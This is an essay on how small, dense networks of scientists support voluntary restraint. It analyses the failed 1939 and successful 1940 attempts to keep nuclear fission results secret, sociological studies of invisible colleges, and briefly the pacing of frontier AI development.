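# Invisible colleges and elite networks as the social basis of coordinated scientific restraint

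## What scientific restraint is and why small networks are thought to make it possible

In early April 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, cabled the French physicist Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Szilard said that he and his colleagues were holding back papers on the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits, for fear of misuse in Europe, and asked whether Joliot would delay his own. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and favored publishing. Szilard's colleagues then asked their journal to print the American papers, ending that spring's attempt to keep the results among a few trusted laboratories.

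Szilard was asking for scientific restraint, which is a choice by researchers not to publish a result, not to do an experiment, or to advance more slowly than they could. No law compelled anyone to agree, and Joliot did not. Other researchers have agreed to such restraint, most famously the molecular biologists who paused some experiments on recombined DNA in the 1970s. In 2026 the question came up again among the companies that build the most capable AI models. One explanation for why such agreements sometimes hold is that the scientists belonged to small, dense networks in which people knew one another, breaches became known, and a few leading figures could get the rest to agree.

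### Withholding, moratorium and slower development

Withholding means keeping a finished result out of print. The researcher already knows the answer, so the main risk is losing priority, the recognition that goes to whoever reports a discovery first. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct the French team's reasons against withholding. Two of those reasons concerned priority. Rivals who published might eclipse the team, and without a record of being first, the team might have trouble raising money for work on nuclear power.

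Withholding results is harder on young scientists. Szilard later argued that nobody should ask physicists who had not yet made a name to stay silent without compensation, and he suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries. In their cables, the physicists also proposed a cheaper remedy. Authors would send their papers to the journals as usual, which would fix the date of the discovery, and the journals would delay printing them. This protects priority in principle, but it does less for someone who needs a job next year, because a hiring committee cannot read a paper that a journal is holding back.

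Scientists who comply with a moratorium, an agreed temporary stop to a kind of experiment, lose more than credit, because they never learn the answer. Their equipment may stand idle, a student may lose a thesis topic, and anyone who carries on gains practice in the technique that they miss. If everyone observes the stop, however, no competitor gains an advantage, and nobody has to watch a rival publish a result that they themselves obtained months earlier.

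Slower development is the loosest of these, and for now it mostly concerns companies. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the frontier laboratories (the companies that develop the most capable AI models), calls it pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He means slowing the improvement of those models without halting their training, so that developers have time to make them safe and outsiders have time to check. A company that does this gives up sales and its competitive position. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of such companies wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei, an interested party, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

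How a breach comes to light also depends on the kind of restraint. Someone who breaks a pact of withholding usually does so in print under their own name, though they could instead pass a manuscript quietly to a government. A forbidden experiment can stay secret within one laboratory until somebody talks. When the restraint is slower development, it is hard even to define a breach, because outsiders do not know how fast the company could have gone. Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's, is meant to address this problem.

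### A network of six

An invisible college is an informal network of leading researchers in a specialty who know one another and exchange results before publication. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, took the phrase from the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle and applied it to groups small enough for personal relationships to hold them together. Price (1965) put the typical size at about 100 authors, with a range of 50 to 200. The sociologist Diana Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, recalled that the early studies had to establish whether scientists formed social groups at all or merely read one another's work. The difference matters for restraint because people who know each other only from journals have no confidences to betray or friendships to lose.

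The remaining terms are easiest to explain with an example of six researchers. Ada and Ben send each other drafts of their papers. Both also exchange drafts with Clara and David. Emil exchanges drafts only with Ada, and Fay only with Ben.

The six people have seven ties out of a possible 6 × 5 / 2 = 15, so the density of the network, the share of possible ties that exist, is 7/15, or about 0.47. The core of a network is the few researchers who have ties to one another and to most of the rest. Here the core is Ada and Ben, who have a tie to each other and who each have ties to three of the other four people.

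A person's position in a network has closure when their contacts know one another, so that news of the person's conduct spreads among them. Clara's position has closure because her two contacts, Ada and Ben, know each other, and if she breaks a promise to Ada, Ben will hear of it. Emil's position lacks closure. Ada can complain to Ben about Emil, but Ben gives Emil nothing that he could withdraw in response.

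A central figure is a researcher whose standing or position gives their opinion unusual weight with the others. Ada and Ben are central by position. David has only two ties, but if he had a Nobel Prize, he might be central by standing, and the others might listen to him more than to Ada or Ben.

Density, closure and a strong core are distinct properties of a network. Burt, in *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital*, describes closure as a state in which nobody can escape the notice of the others, and adds that in practice this usually means a dense network. But closure can rise without any change in density. Suppose the same six people rearrange their seven ties so that Ada, Clara and Emil all exchange drafts with one another, Ben, David and Fay do the same, and a single tie between Ada and Ben joins the two groups. The density is still 7/15, but four of the six now have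 contacts who all know each other, compared with two before. Agreement across the whole field has become harder, however, because everything that passes between the groups has to go through Ada and Ben. If those two fall out, nothing passes, whereas in the original arrangement Clara and David would still have connected them.

Borgatti, Jones and Everett (1998), in *Network Measures of Social Capital*, state as a general rule that, at equal density, a network with a core is easier to coordinate than one broken into cliques. Their paper is a survey of measures and has no data of its own. Burt's work suggests a further difficulty with divided networks, which is that a person who links two otherwise separate groups can tell each something different. For example, Ada could promise Ben, in the other group, that her own group will hold back, but not tell her group this.

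### The explanation as a chain

With these terms the social explanation of restraint can take a form definite enough to fail:

1. Few people hold the dangerous knowledge.
2. Those people know one another.
3. If one of them breaks the agreement, the others notice.
4. The breaker loses something of value.
5. Leading figures bring in the undecided.

The model for much of this comes from outside science. In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, Coleman (1988) described New York's wholesale diamond trade, where a merchant would hand a bag of stones to another merchant to examine in private, with no formal insurance against a swap. The merchants lived in the same part of Brooklyn, went to the same synagogues and married into one another's families. A merchant who cheated would have lost those ties. Without them, Coleman argued, the trade would have needed expensive bonding and insurance,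 or could not have taken place. One question for the cases is whether scientists have anything comparable to lose.

Small numbers matter because one capable outsider can publish what everyone else has withheld. In a letter of 19 April 1939, Joliot told Szilard that he agreed with the principle of a pact, but that to be effective it would have to cover every laboratory able to take up the question. The claim that few people hold the relevant knowledge would be weaker if competent groups were at work outside the network, or if several teams reached the same result independently within weeks. The number of rivals researchers believe they have also matters, because a physicist who imagines many has a reason to publish even if there are none.

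The acquaintance link fails if the people who complied were strangers, or if well-connected researchers complied no more often than isolated ones. The theory also has a gap. *How to integrate theories of norm emergence* (Opp, 2026) inserts several steps between close relationships and the norms they are supposed to produce, including the difficulty of reaching an arrangement and the cooperation of those involved, and adds the presence of "overarching norms" as a further condition. In science the overarching norm has long been openness. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University when Szilard made his appeal, held that publication was basic to scientific morality. Members of a close network can enforce openness just as well as secrecy, so ties alone do not predict which one they will enforce.

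A breach that colleagues missed for a long time, or that a journalist or an official found first, would be evidence against the claim that members of a small network notice each other's breaches. A case in which everybody seems to have complied is weaker evidence than it looks, since an undetected breach leaves the same record. Weart remarks that any attempt to keep a secret is by its nature difficult to observe, and this applies to historians as well as participants.

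Coleman linked closure to punishment in a line that Burt quotes: "Reputation cannot arise in an open structure." The punishment is an informal sanction, a penalty that people impose without rules or courts, such as lost trust, lost invitations or an end to sharing. According to a passage from Price in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, members of an invisible college gain their peers' approval, prestige and early sight of work in progress. An excluded researcher would read in print what the others had known for months.

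Exclusion also hurts the people who impose it, because they no longer see the drafts of a colleague who may be very good. This link would be weakened if people known to have broken the restraint kept their collaborators, invitations and grants, or if the fame of publishing first was plainly worth more than anything they lost. The link may also fail where restraint succeeded, because people may have complied out of fear of the weapon or the pathogen, without considering their colleagues' displeasure. Letters written at the time can help to distinguish these motives, since both lead to the same outcome. A closed network may also punish inaccurately. Burt reports that closure is as strongly associated with distrust and character assassination as with trust.

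Weart suggests that the French might have found the 1939 scheme more plausible if Fermi, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr or a leading American scientist had written to them about it. As far as they knew, it came from two Central European refugees on the outskirts of the Columbia group. Weart is judging something that did not happen, and the French had other objections that a famous signature would not have removed. The idea that prominent supporters persuade others to join would look weak if the undecided stayed away despite such support, or if most people had joined before anyone prominent spoke. Prominence can also hinder restraint when the person with the most standing refuses.

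On this explanation, restraint requires all five links, so a failed attempt does not refute it. If each link held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are invented and the links are surely not independent, but failures should be common even if the explanation is right. A failure can show which link broke. A success can be stronger evidence against the explanation, because if restraint held even though the researchers were strangers, or even though those who broke it lost nothing, something else sustained it. Inferring that a group was close-knit from the fact that it reached agreement assumes the conclusion, so the evidence for the ties (letters, visits, shared laboratories, joint papers) has to come from before the agreement.

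### What else could explain restraint

Five other explanations compete with the network account.

| Explanation | How it would produce restraint | Pattern that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| War | Researchers keep quiet for their country's sake, whoever their friends are | Restraint begins and ends with the danger of war and extends to strangers |
| Scarce materials | Few laboratories have the equipment or substances for the work | Restraint ends when supplies become easy to get, though the network is the same |
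| Journal editors | A few editors delay or refuse papers | Authors try to publish and editors stop them, while experiments continue |
| Funders' rules | Researchers fear for their grants | Restraint starts on the date of the rule and stops where the funding stops |
| Little to gain | The work promises no great discovery, money or fame | Restraint gives way once the prospects improve |

War is the most serious rival to small networks as an explanation for restraint in nuclear physics. Weart found that after September 1939 scientists in France, Germany and Britain held back work of possible military interest, while publication in neutral countries, including the United States, went on almost as before. Restraint thus depended on whether a country was at war, even where physicists had friends on the other side of the Atlantic.

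Some rival explanations are hard to separate from the explanation based on small networks. Few people may hold the knowledge because materials are scarce. Scarcity and acquaintance then work together, and it is useful to ask what happens when only one of them changes. An editor may also belong to the invisible college and delay a paper as a favor to friends. In 1939 John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, handled nearly every important American physics paper, and Szilard's circle approached him directly, so his power as editor was hard to distinguish from the network's influence.

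Having little to gain from an experiment is easy to confuse with doubting its danger, but the two have opposite effects on restraint. Researchers who expect nothing from an experiment can easily give it up, while those who think that a bomb is many years away, if it ever comes, as the French did, see less reason to give up anything.

The most informative comparisons are between laboratories in a single case that shared a country, funder and journals, but where only one had close ties to the people proposing restraint. If both laboratories complied, or both refused, the ties explain little.

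## How nuclear physicists tried to keep fission results secret, 1939 to 1940

Physicists in the United States tried twice to keep results on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium, out of print. They failed in the spring of 1939 and succeeded in the summer of 1940. Both attempts involved many of the same people, the same journal and nearly the same plan, so their friendships and the plan are not enough to explain why the second attempt worked.

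### The network before the war

A few research centers led nuclear physics in the 1930s: Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, Enrico Fermi's team in Rome, and the groups around Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie in Paris and around Otto Hahn and Lise Meitner in Berlin. American laboratories were catching up, above all Ernest Lawrence's at Berkeley. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018), the historian describes an international community of friendly rivals who gladly exchanged ideas at conferences, then went home and tried to publish first. Lawrence even sent people to Paris to help Joliot build a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator.

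Refugees added new links to the network. Fermi moved to Columbia University because Italy's race laws affected his Jewish wife. Meitner escaped from Berlin and, with Otto Frisch of Copenhagen, worked out that fission explained Hahn's puzzling results. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, all Hungarians, had settled in the United States, as had the Austrian Victor Weisskopf. Szilard and Joliot had corresponded since at least November 1937, when Joliot offered Szilard the use of a Paris accelerator for an experiment. Joliot therefore already knew Szilard when he received his appeal in 1939.

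Nobody joined this network formally, so its size is hard to state. In January 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton published a review of fission research that cited nearly a hundred papers from the preceding year. Far fewer groups could do the decisive experiments. Weart found that early in 1939 only Columbia and Paris were testing whether uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. Fermi and the French both believed laboratories everywhere were working on the question, which gave them a reason to hurry.

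The network of nuclear physicists was already bad at keeping secrets in January 1939. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces how news of the discovery spread. Bohr learned of it from Frisch on 3 January and hoped to keep quiet until the Europeans had published their papers, but the news slipped out at a Princeton journal club on 16 January. Bohr and Fermi announced the European discovery at a Washington conference on 26 January. The next day, John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his laboratory notebook that his group had agreed to keep its own confirmation "rigorously quiet" because of the international implications. A newspaper reported the European discovery on its front page on 28 January.

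Some important physicists also learned of fission from the press rather than from colleagues, including those at Berkeley, which had one of the strongest nuclear laboratories in the world. Luis Alvarez read about it in the *San Francisco Chronicle* while having his hair cut and rushed out before the barber had finished.

### The attempt of spring 1939

Szilard had wanted secrecy for years before fission was discovered. In 1933 he began to think about a chain reaction, in which particles released by one nucleus set off the next. By 1935 he was proposing to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He also patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to Weart, leading British physicists thought the reaction wouldn't work,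 and they were right about the versions Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money from the patents, and they were not used to secrecy in science.

Fission made the idea much more plausible. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls asking the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi to urge secrecy on Fermi. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When the two went to ask why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the danger, while he took it to mean assuming the worst.

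Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February, partly because of a misunderstanding. A Columbia secretary had opened by mistake a telegram from Hans Halban, one of Joliot's collaborators, which said that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard guessed that the French were working on fission and keeping quiet until they were ready to publish. In his letter he raised the possibility of bombs, but he called the letter merely a precaution and said that he would cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned his own fission experiments and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but did not mention secrecy. The French answered neither letter. When weeks passed without a cable, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

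On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons from fission at Columbia, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with a friend's $2,000. Fermi's group found them too. The two groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Teller argued with Fermi about whether to publish. Fermi thought they should, but he said that this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

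Almost at once they learned that Joliot, Halban and their colleague Lew Kowarski had reported the neutrons in *Nature*. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depends. He argued that if Columbia kept silent, Joliot would have to agree to secrecy, because the Columbia group would see his results while withholding its own. This was the only informal sanction anyone proposed in 1939. Fermi was unconvinced, and they left the decision to George Pegram, head of the physics department.

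While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends looked for support abroad. Weisskopf signed the cable of 31 March to Paris because he and Halban were close friends. Under the plan, journals would date papers but delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Weisskopf also cabled Patrick Blackett in Manchester, and Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac. Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate.

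Bohr, who was visiting Princeton, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and that anyone could hide important results from military experts. He went along anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to publish nothing on the subject without consulting him, though he apparently did not mail it at once. Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to cooperate, and John Tate of the *Physical Review* was ready to put other interested authors in touch.

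About a week's work had won a great deal of support, but most of the supporters had little to lose by keeping their results secret. Tuve's group had found only delayed neutrons, which appear seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Only Columbia and Paris had the results that mattered, and the physicists at Columbia disagreed among themselves.

### Why Paris refused

The French cabled around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news agency, Science Service, had told the press about the Carnegie work in February. Szilard replied that this work concerned only the harmless delayed neutrons, and that the Carnegie group had since agreed to the proposal. Joliot's final answer was to publish.

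Accounts differ on why Joliot refused. In his letter of 19 April, he told Szilard that the request had embarrassed him and that he understood it well. The only reasons he gave were that other laboratories were working on the question and that journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy was at stake. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, suggests that he refused because the *Physical Review* had published one letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

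According to Weart, the French team later gave a longer list of reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, and they doubted that manuscripts circulated privately among four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. A Science Service release had wrongly presented their discovery as a confirmation of Carnegie's, so they seemed to be losing credit as well as secrecy. They also worried about priority and about money for nuclear power.

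Joliot may have left priority out of his letter because it was awkward to admit to a rival, or his colleagues may have given it more weight in hindsight. Priority certainly mattered inside the team. Kowarski was working part-time as Joliot's secretary when Halban suggested bringing him into the fission work. According to Kowarski's story, as Weart retold it to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Joliot hesitated because the work could establish Kowarski's reputation.

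Fermi's February letter makes it easier to accept Weart's suggestion that the plan would have looked more plausible coming from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. Fermi, the most eminent man at Columbia, had written to Paris about fission without mentioning secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect him to publish. A second letter from him might have removed that fear, but it would not have met Joliot's own objection that other laboratories had not been approached.

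According to *The Intellectual Migration*, Rabi warned Szilard at Columbia that everybody else in the group opposed withholding and that his position would become difficult and eventually impossible. The threat was serious because Szilard was a guest with three months' permission to do experiments. In this close group, the informal sanction thus favored openness.

Pegram decided to publish, and he later told Szilard that this was partly because Rabi had concluded that the Columbia results were no longer secret. On a visit to Illinois, Rabi had found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew them. Szilard had told Goldhaber the results under a pledge of secrecy. When results circulate privately, people who do not know who is on the list can easily mistake trusted sharing for a leak.

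On 22 April *Nature* printed a second French paper, with an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. Governments began to act within days. According to Badash and colleagues, two Hamburg chemists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. On 29 April a conference called by the Reich Ministry of Education decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. In Britain a minister was already asking colleagues to buy up Belgian uranium, and Soviet physicists were discussing a bomb.

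Weart calls the failure disastrous, and the paper plainly set off official work in Germany and Britain. It is less clear how long silence would have delayed that work. Germans had discovered fission and could have looked for the neutrons themselves. The French figure was also too high. The true value is about 2.5 neutrons per fission, and Columbia had estimated about two. If the French had joined the pact and it had later broken down, the first published number might have been lower and alarmed fewer people.

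### How American physicists went silent in 1940

Szilard did not give up, and in July 1939 he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that it might still be possible to stop some kinds of publication later, as a second line of defense. By the end of the year the countries at war had stopped publishing on fission, but American journals had not.

That autumn President Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard proposed to Briggs a fund for young physicists. Weart presumes he did so because younger men at Columbia had objected to the sacrifice. The committee did almost nothing. At its meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

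By then Szilard had withheld a paper of his own, which contained detailed calculations for a reactor made of uranium and carbon. The carbon would serve as a moderator, slowing neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Weart presents withholding the paper as the one step within Szilard's power, but Szilard describes a less selfless motive in *The Intellectual Migration*. He was frustrated that the government was doing nothing, and he told Albert Einstein that he would publish unless officials asked him not to and took some action. Einstein passed the message on in a letter meant for the White House.

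Szilard's correspondence with the *Physical Review* fits this account. He sent the full paper on 14 February and told Tate that certain departments might ask for a delay, though he did not think it likely. Tate accepted the paper in April. On 23 May Szilard asked him to hold it, at Briggs's request. The paper was thus a real secret that Szilard also used as leverage.

Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, had less to bargain with. In late April Szilard persuaded him to hold back his doctoral thesis, already in proof, on how uranium absorbs neutrons. Szilard had wanted the fund for physicists like Anderson.

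Fermi and Anderson had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a carbon reactor could work. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had decided in favor of publishing a year earlier, then asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi complied, accepting a decision he thought wrong, as he had in March 1939.

The next dangerous paper was a draft for the *Physical Review* that Turner enclosed in his *Letter to Leo Szilard* (1940), dated 27 May. It was about getting atomic energy from uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which does not easily sustain a chain reaction. Turner argued that if uranium-238 absorbed neutrons in a reactor, it would turn through a series of steps into a new element that would itself split. This element was plutonium, which the Americans later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner thought the idea too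 speculative to do harm but left the judgment to others. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort was under way, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed the first step of Turner's process anyway. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported that uranium struck by neutrons produced element 93, neptunium. Weart writes that they had simply not connected their work with fission. Physicists from as far away as Britain protested. Lawrence had probably heard of Szilard's plan on a visit to New York in 1939, but the paper was still published. Szilard (1940) wrote to ask him to prevent leaks if his laboratory found that the next element in the series could split.

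Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already found a more formal way to restrict publication. He had known Szilard and Wigner for years, and long conversations with them had convinced him that secrecy was needed. His recent election to the National Academy of Sciences had given him a place in its National Research Council, where he proposed censorship. The Smyth Report dates his proposal to April 1940, and Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The Council set up a committee to cover all research of possible military interest. Breit chaired the subcommittee on uranium, whose other members included Pegram, Wigner, Briggs and the chemist Harold Urey.

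Without waiting for instructions, Breit wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. He circulated the papers by mail to the subcommittee, which cleared the harmless ones and withheld the rest from all but a limited number of researchers. He told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the subcommittee controlled what American physicists published on fission.

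### What had changed since 1939

The two attempts differ on most of the five links in the social explanation of restraint.

| Link | Spring 1939 | Summer 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Few people hold the knowledge | Two laboratories had the key result but imagined many rivals | More people had dangerous results, but war had silenced the British and French |
| They know one another | Friendships joined New York, Paris and Copenhagen | Breit's friends started the plan, which also reached strangers |
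| Others notice a breach | Everyone saw the French paper, but only in print | Editors showed doubtful papers to Breit before printing them |
| The breaker loses something | Columbia could have shut Joliot out but gave up first | An author had little chance to break the agreement in an American journal |
| Leading figures bring in the rest | Fermi yielded reluctantly, Bohr doubted, and neither urged Joliot to join | Pegram, Urey and Lawrence gave their support |

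The small number of laboratories and the close friendships among physicists were not enough to keep fission results secret in 1939, because they did not give Joliot confidence in people he had not heard from. Weisskopf's friendship with Halban got the proposal for secrecy a serious hearing in Paris, but it could not guarantee what Fermi would do or make a bomb seem near to men who expected one only in the distant future, if at all.

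The war changed this more than anything else did. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis." The United States was still neutral, but fear of Germany had grown. The German army was defeating France as Breit's letters went out, and reports had reached Washington that a large part of a Berlin research institute was now working on uranium. The war had also removed the need to persuade the French and the British, who already had their own reasons for silence, so Breit needed agreement only from the Americans.

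The war only partly explains the timing. Szilard and Anderson had held back papers before the German attack on France in May, while McMillan and Abelson published after it. Some physicists were willing to keep silent earlier than others, and even a willing physicist might not recognize a dangerous result. Breit, in his official post, and the editors solved this second problem by having someone else read papers before publication. An author no longer had to know Szilard or see what his own work implied.

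Editors also played a part in 1939, when Tate's journal held the Columbia papers, but it did so at the authors' request and printed them when the authors changed their minds. Under Breit's system the subcommittee advised the editors, so one impatient research group could no longer end the arrangement. Breit's post also let him write to every editor at once on behalf of a national body, whereas Szilard had had to persuade one author at a time and hint at official backing that scarcely existed.

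It gave him no legal power. Weart is right that the government had no legal role in the system, but he overstates the point when he writes that it did not participate, because Briggs sat on the subcommittee and had personally asked Szilard to wait. The Smyth Report praises the scientists' "complete cooperation". A breach in print would have been hard to miss, so this is fairly good evidence that the restraint held in journals. It is weaker evidence about how long voluntary restraint can last, because most of the physicists soon went into war work and the subcommittee then received few papers.

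Both plans protected priority in much the same way, so this cannot explain the difference, but the physicists eventually got their credit. In March 1946 Tate listed 18 papers that their authors had voluntarily withheld, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published After World War II* (2024). Many appeared in that April's issue, including two reports on plutonium from early 1941 by Glenn Seaborg and colleagues at Berkeley. McMillan, whose neptunium paper had caused the protests, was an author of the first report. The earlier publication did him no lasting harm, and he and Seaborg shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

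Even Szilard, the leading advocate of secrecy, made sure he could prove the dates of his work. He found an error in his reactor paper a few days after submitting it, and mailed himself a copy of the corrected page so that the postmark of 21 February 1940 would prove when he had made the change. In 1946 he sent the page to Tate as evidence.

### What the secrecy achieved

The strongest case for the secrecy of 1940 concerns carbon. German physicists measured carbon later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, but never obtained enough of it. Weart argues that the course of the war might conceivably have changed if Fermi had published his value for carbon's neutron absorption.

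Later research on the German project makes this less likely. According to the historian Mark Walker, the physicist Wilhelm Hanle showed that impurities in the carbon had spoiled the German measurement. The army's weapons office knew this but judged that sufficiently pure graphite, the form of carbon needed, would cost too much, and it expected to get heavy water from Norway. On this account, American secrecy alone does not explain why the Germans did not use graphite. Fermi's result could still have mattered, because it would have shown them that someone had obtained graphite that was pure enough.

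The secrecy also kept the carbon measurement from friendly countries. The French team had committed itself to heavy water, and when Halban and Kowarski escaped to England, the British followed their lead and considered carbon an unlikely choice. Withholding Turner's paper may have denied the Germans a useful clue, but British physicists were considering the same route within seven months, perhaps with help from the neptunium paper. By December 1940 Cockcroft was suggesting in a letter that plutonium deserved investigation.

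In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the armed forces, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on fission. He found that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. His letter was not the only warning, since Soviet intelligence had already obtained reports on the British project. Breit's subcommittee was only partly responsible for the silence Flerov noticed, because by 1942 many of the missing physicists were working on the bomb and would have stopped publishing even if nobody had asked them to withhold a paper.

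## What studies of invisible colleges have measured

Sociologists began measuring networks of scientists in the 1960s to learn how sciences grow, not to study restraint. Their results still bear on restraint because they show how few people make up the core of a specialty, how everyone else connects to that core, and how long this structure lasts.

### From Boyle's letters to Price's lectures

Robert Boyle wrote of an "invisible college" in letters of 1646 and 1647. He meant a few acquaintances who shared an interest in useful knowledge of nature, and historians still disagree about who they were. Later writers connected the phrase with the circles that founded the Royal Society in 1660. Price revived the phrase in lectures he gave in 1962 and published the next year as *Little Science, Big Science*. The lecture series was named after George Pegram, the Columbia physicist who had decided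 in 1939 to publish the fission results.

Price argued that when a country had only a hundred or so scientists, one national society could hold them all. Once even small branches of a science had outgrown that size, he argued, the leading people in each formed their own groups. They met on a circuit of institutes and summer schools, so that within a few years "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else" (quoted by Quality Research International). Taken literally, this describes a core with a network density close to 1.

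Price recruited people to test that hypothesis. Crane recalls a small conference in his office at Yale for several researchers who were starting to work on the subject, including herself and Nicholas Mullins.

### A memo exchange in biochemistry

Price found a good test case of an invisible college in the Information Exchange Groups run by the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency. In 1961 the agency began to copy unpublished papers and mail them among the biologists who joined these groups. The first group started with 32 scientists who studied how cells make ATP, the molecule that cells use to store and move energy. Only active researchers could join, and they either applied or were nominated by a member.

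Price and Donald Beaver analyzed this group's memos in *Collaboration in an Invisible College* (1966), treating joint authorship as a tie between researchers. They found a core of very active researchers surrounded by a large floating population of people who wrote a memo or two with someone in the core and then disappeared from the record. Garfield (2005) noted that the later edition of Price's book reprints the paper almost unchanged as a chapter, without acknowledging Beaver as co-author.

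The exchange got drafts to competitors within weeks, but researchers in this field still argued into the 1970s about the basic mechanism by which cells make ATP. A group can therefore communicate very well and still fail to settle a question on which its members have staked their reputations. This matters for restraint because people must usually agree that a danger is real before they will give anything up to avoid it.

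### Crane's rural sociologists and mathematicians

Diana Crane mailed questionnaires to scientists who had published on how farmers take up new techniques. She asked about their ties to others, such as collaboration, thesis supervision and influence on their work. In the abstract of her 1969 paper, Crane wrote that one could infer that the field had a social organization if its scientists had more ties with one another than with outsiders and if some took part in the field more than others.

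The field did not clearly meet her first condition. Respondents named outsiders about as often as insiders, by 51 percent to 49 according to The Science and Society Blog's *Diana Crane* (2011). But their outside contacts were scattered, and only one outsider received more than ten mentions. The second condition held much better. Crane sorted the scientists by how much they had published in the area and whether they had stayed in it:

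| Group | Papers in the area | Stayed in the area | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| High producers | More than 10 | Yes | 8 |
| Medium producers | 4 to 10 | Yes | 11 |
| Aspirants | Fewer than 4 | Yes | 33 |
| Defectors | 4 to 10 | No | 9 |
| Transients | Fewer than 4 | No | 86 |

The eight high producers, about 5 percent of the 147, connected the field's members. They had close ties to one another, members of the other groups often named them, and they had supervised or written papers with many of the rest.

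To find indirect ties, Crane used a method developed by the sociologist James Coleman. The method uses a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for every scientist and a 1 wherever the scientist in the row names the one in the column. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the number of two-step routes between each pair, and multiplying by the original matrix again gives the number of three-step routes. In the six-person network of Ada, Ben and their colleagues, only 7 of the 15 pairs have a direct tie. Another seven pairs can reach each other in two steps, and the last pair, Emil and Fay, can do so in three, through Ada and Ben. Everyone in the network is therefore connected, even though its density is only 0.47. Crane found the same pattern on a larger scale. A tie to even one highly productive scientist brought a less productive one into a large network of influence.

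This kind of network could help coordinate restraint by spreading news, but it is poorly suited to punishing violations. A warning can pass from Emil to Fay through two go-betweens, but Fay, like Ben, has nothing to withdraw from Emil if he breaks an agreement. A network can have the kind of reach Crane found with very little closure.

In her data, nearly two-thirds of the 147 had left the area, and an informal sanction might not affect people like them. Someone who publishes two papers on a subject and moves on has little reason to fear its leaders' disapproval, yet one paper from such a person can reveal a dangerous result. Supervision partly addresses this, since some of these people presumably wrote their papers as students and needed a reference afterwards.

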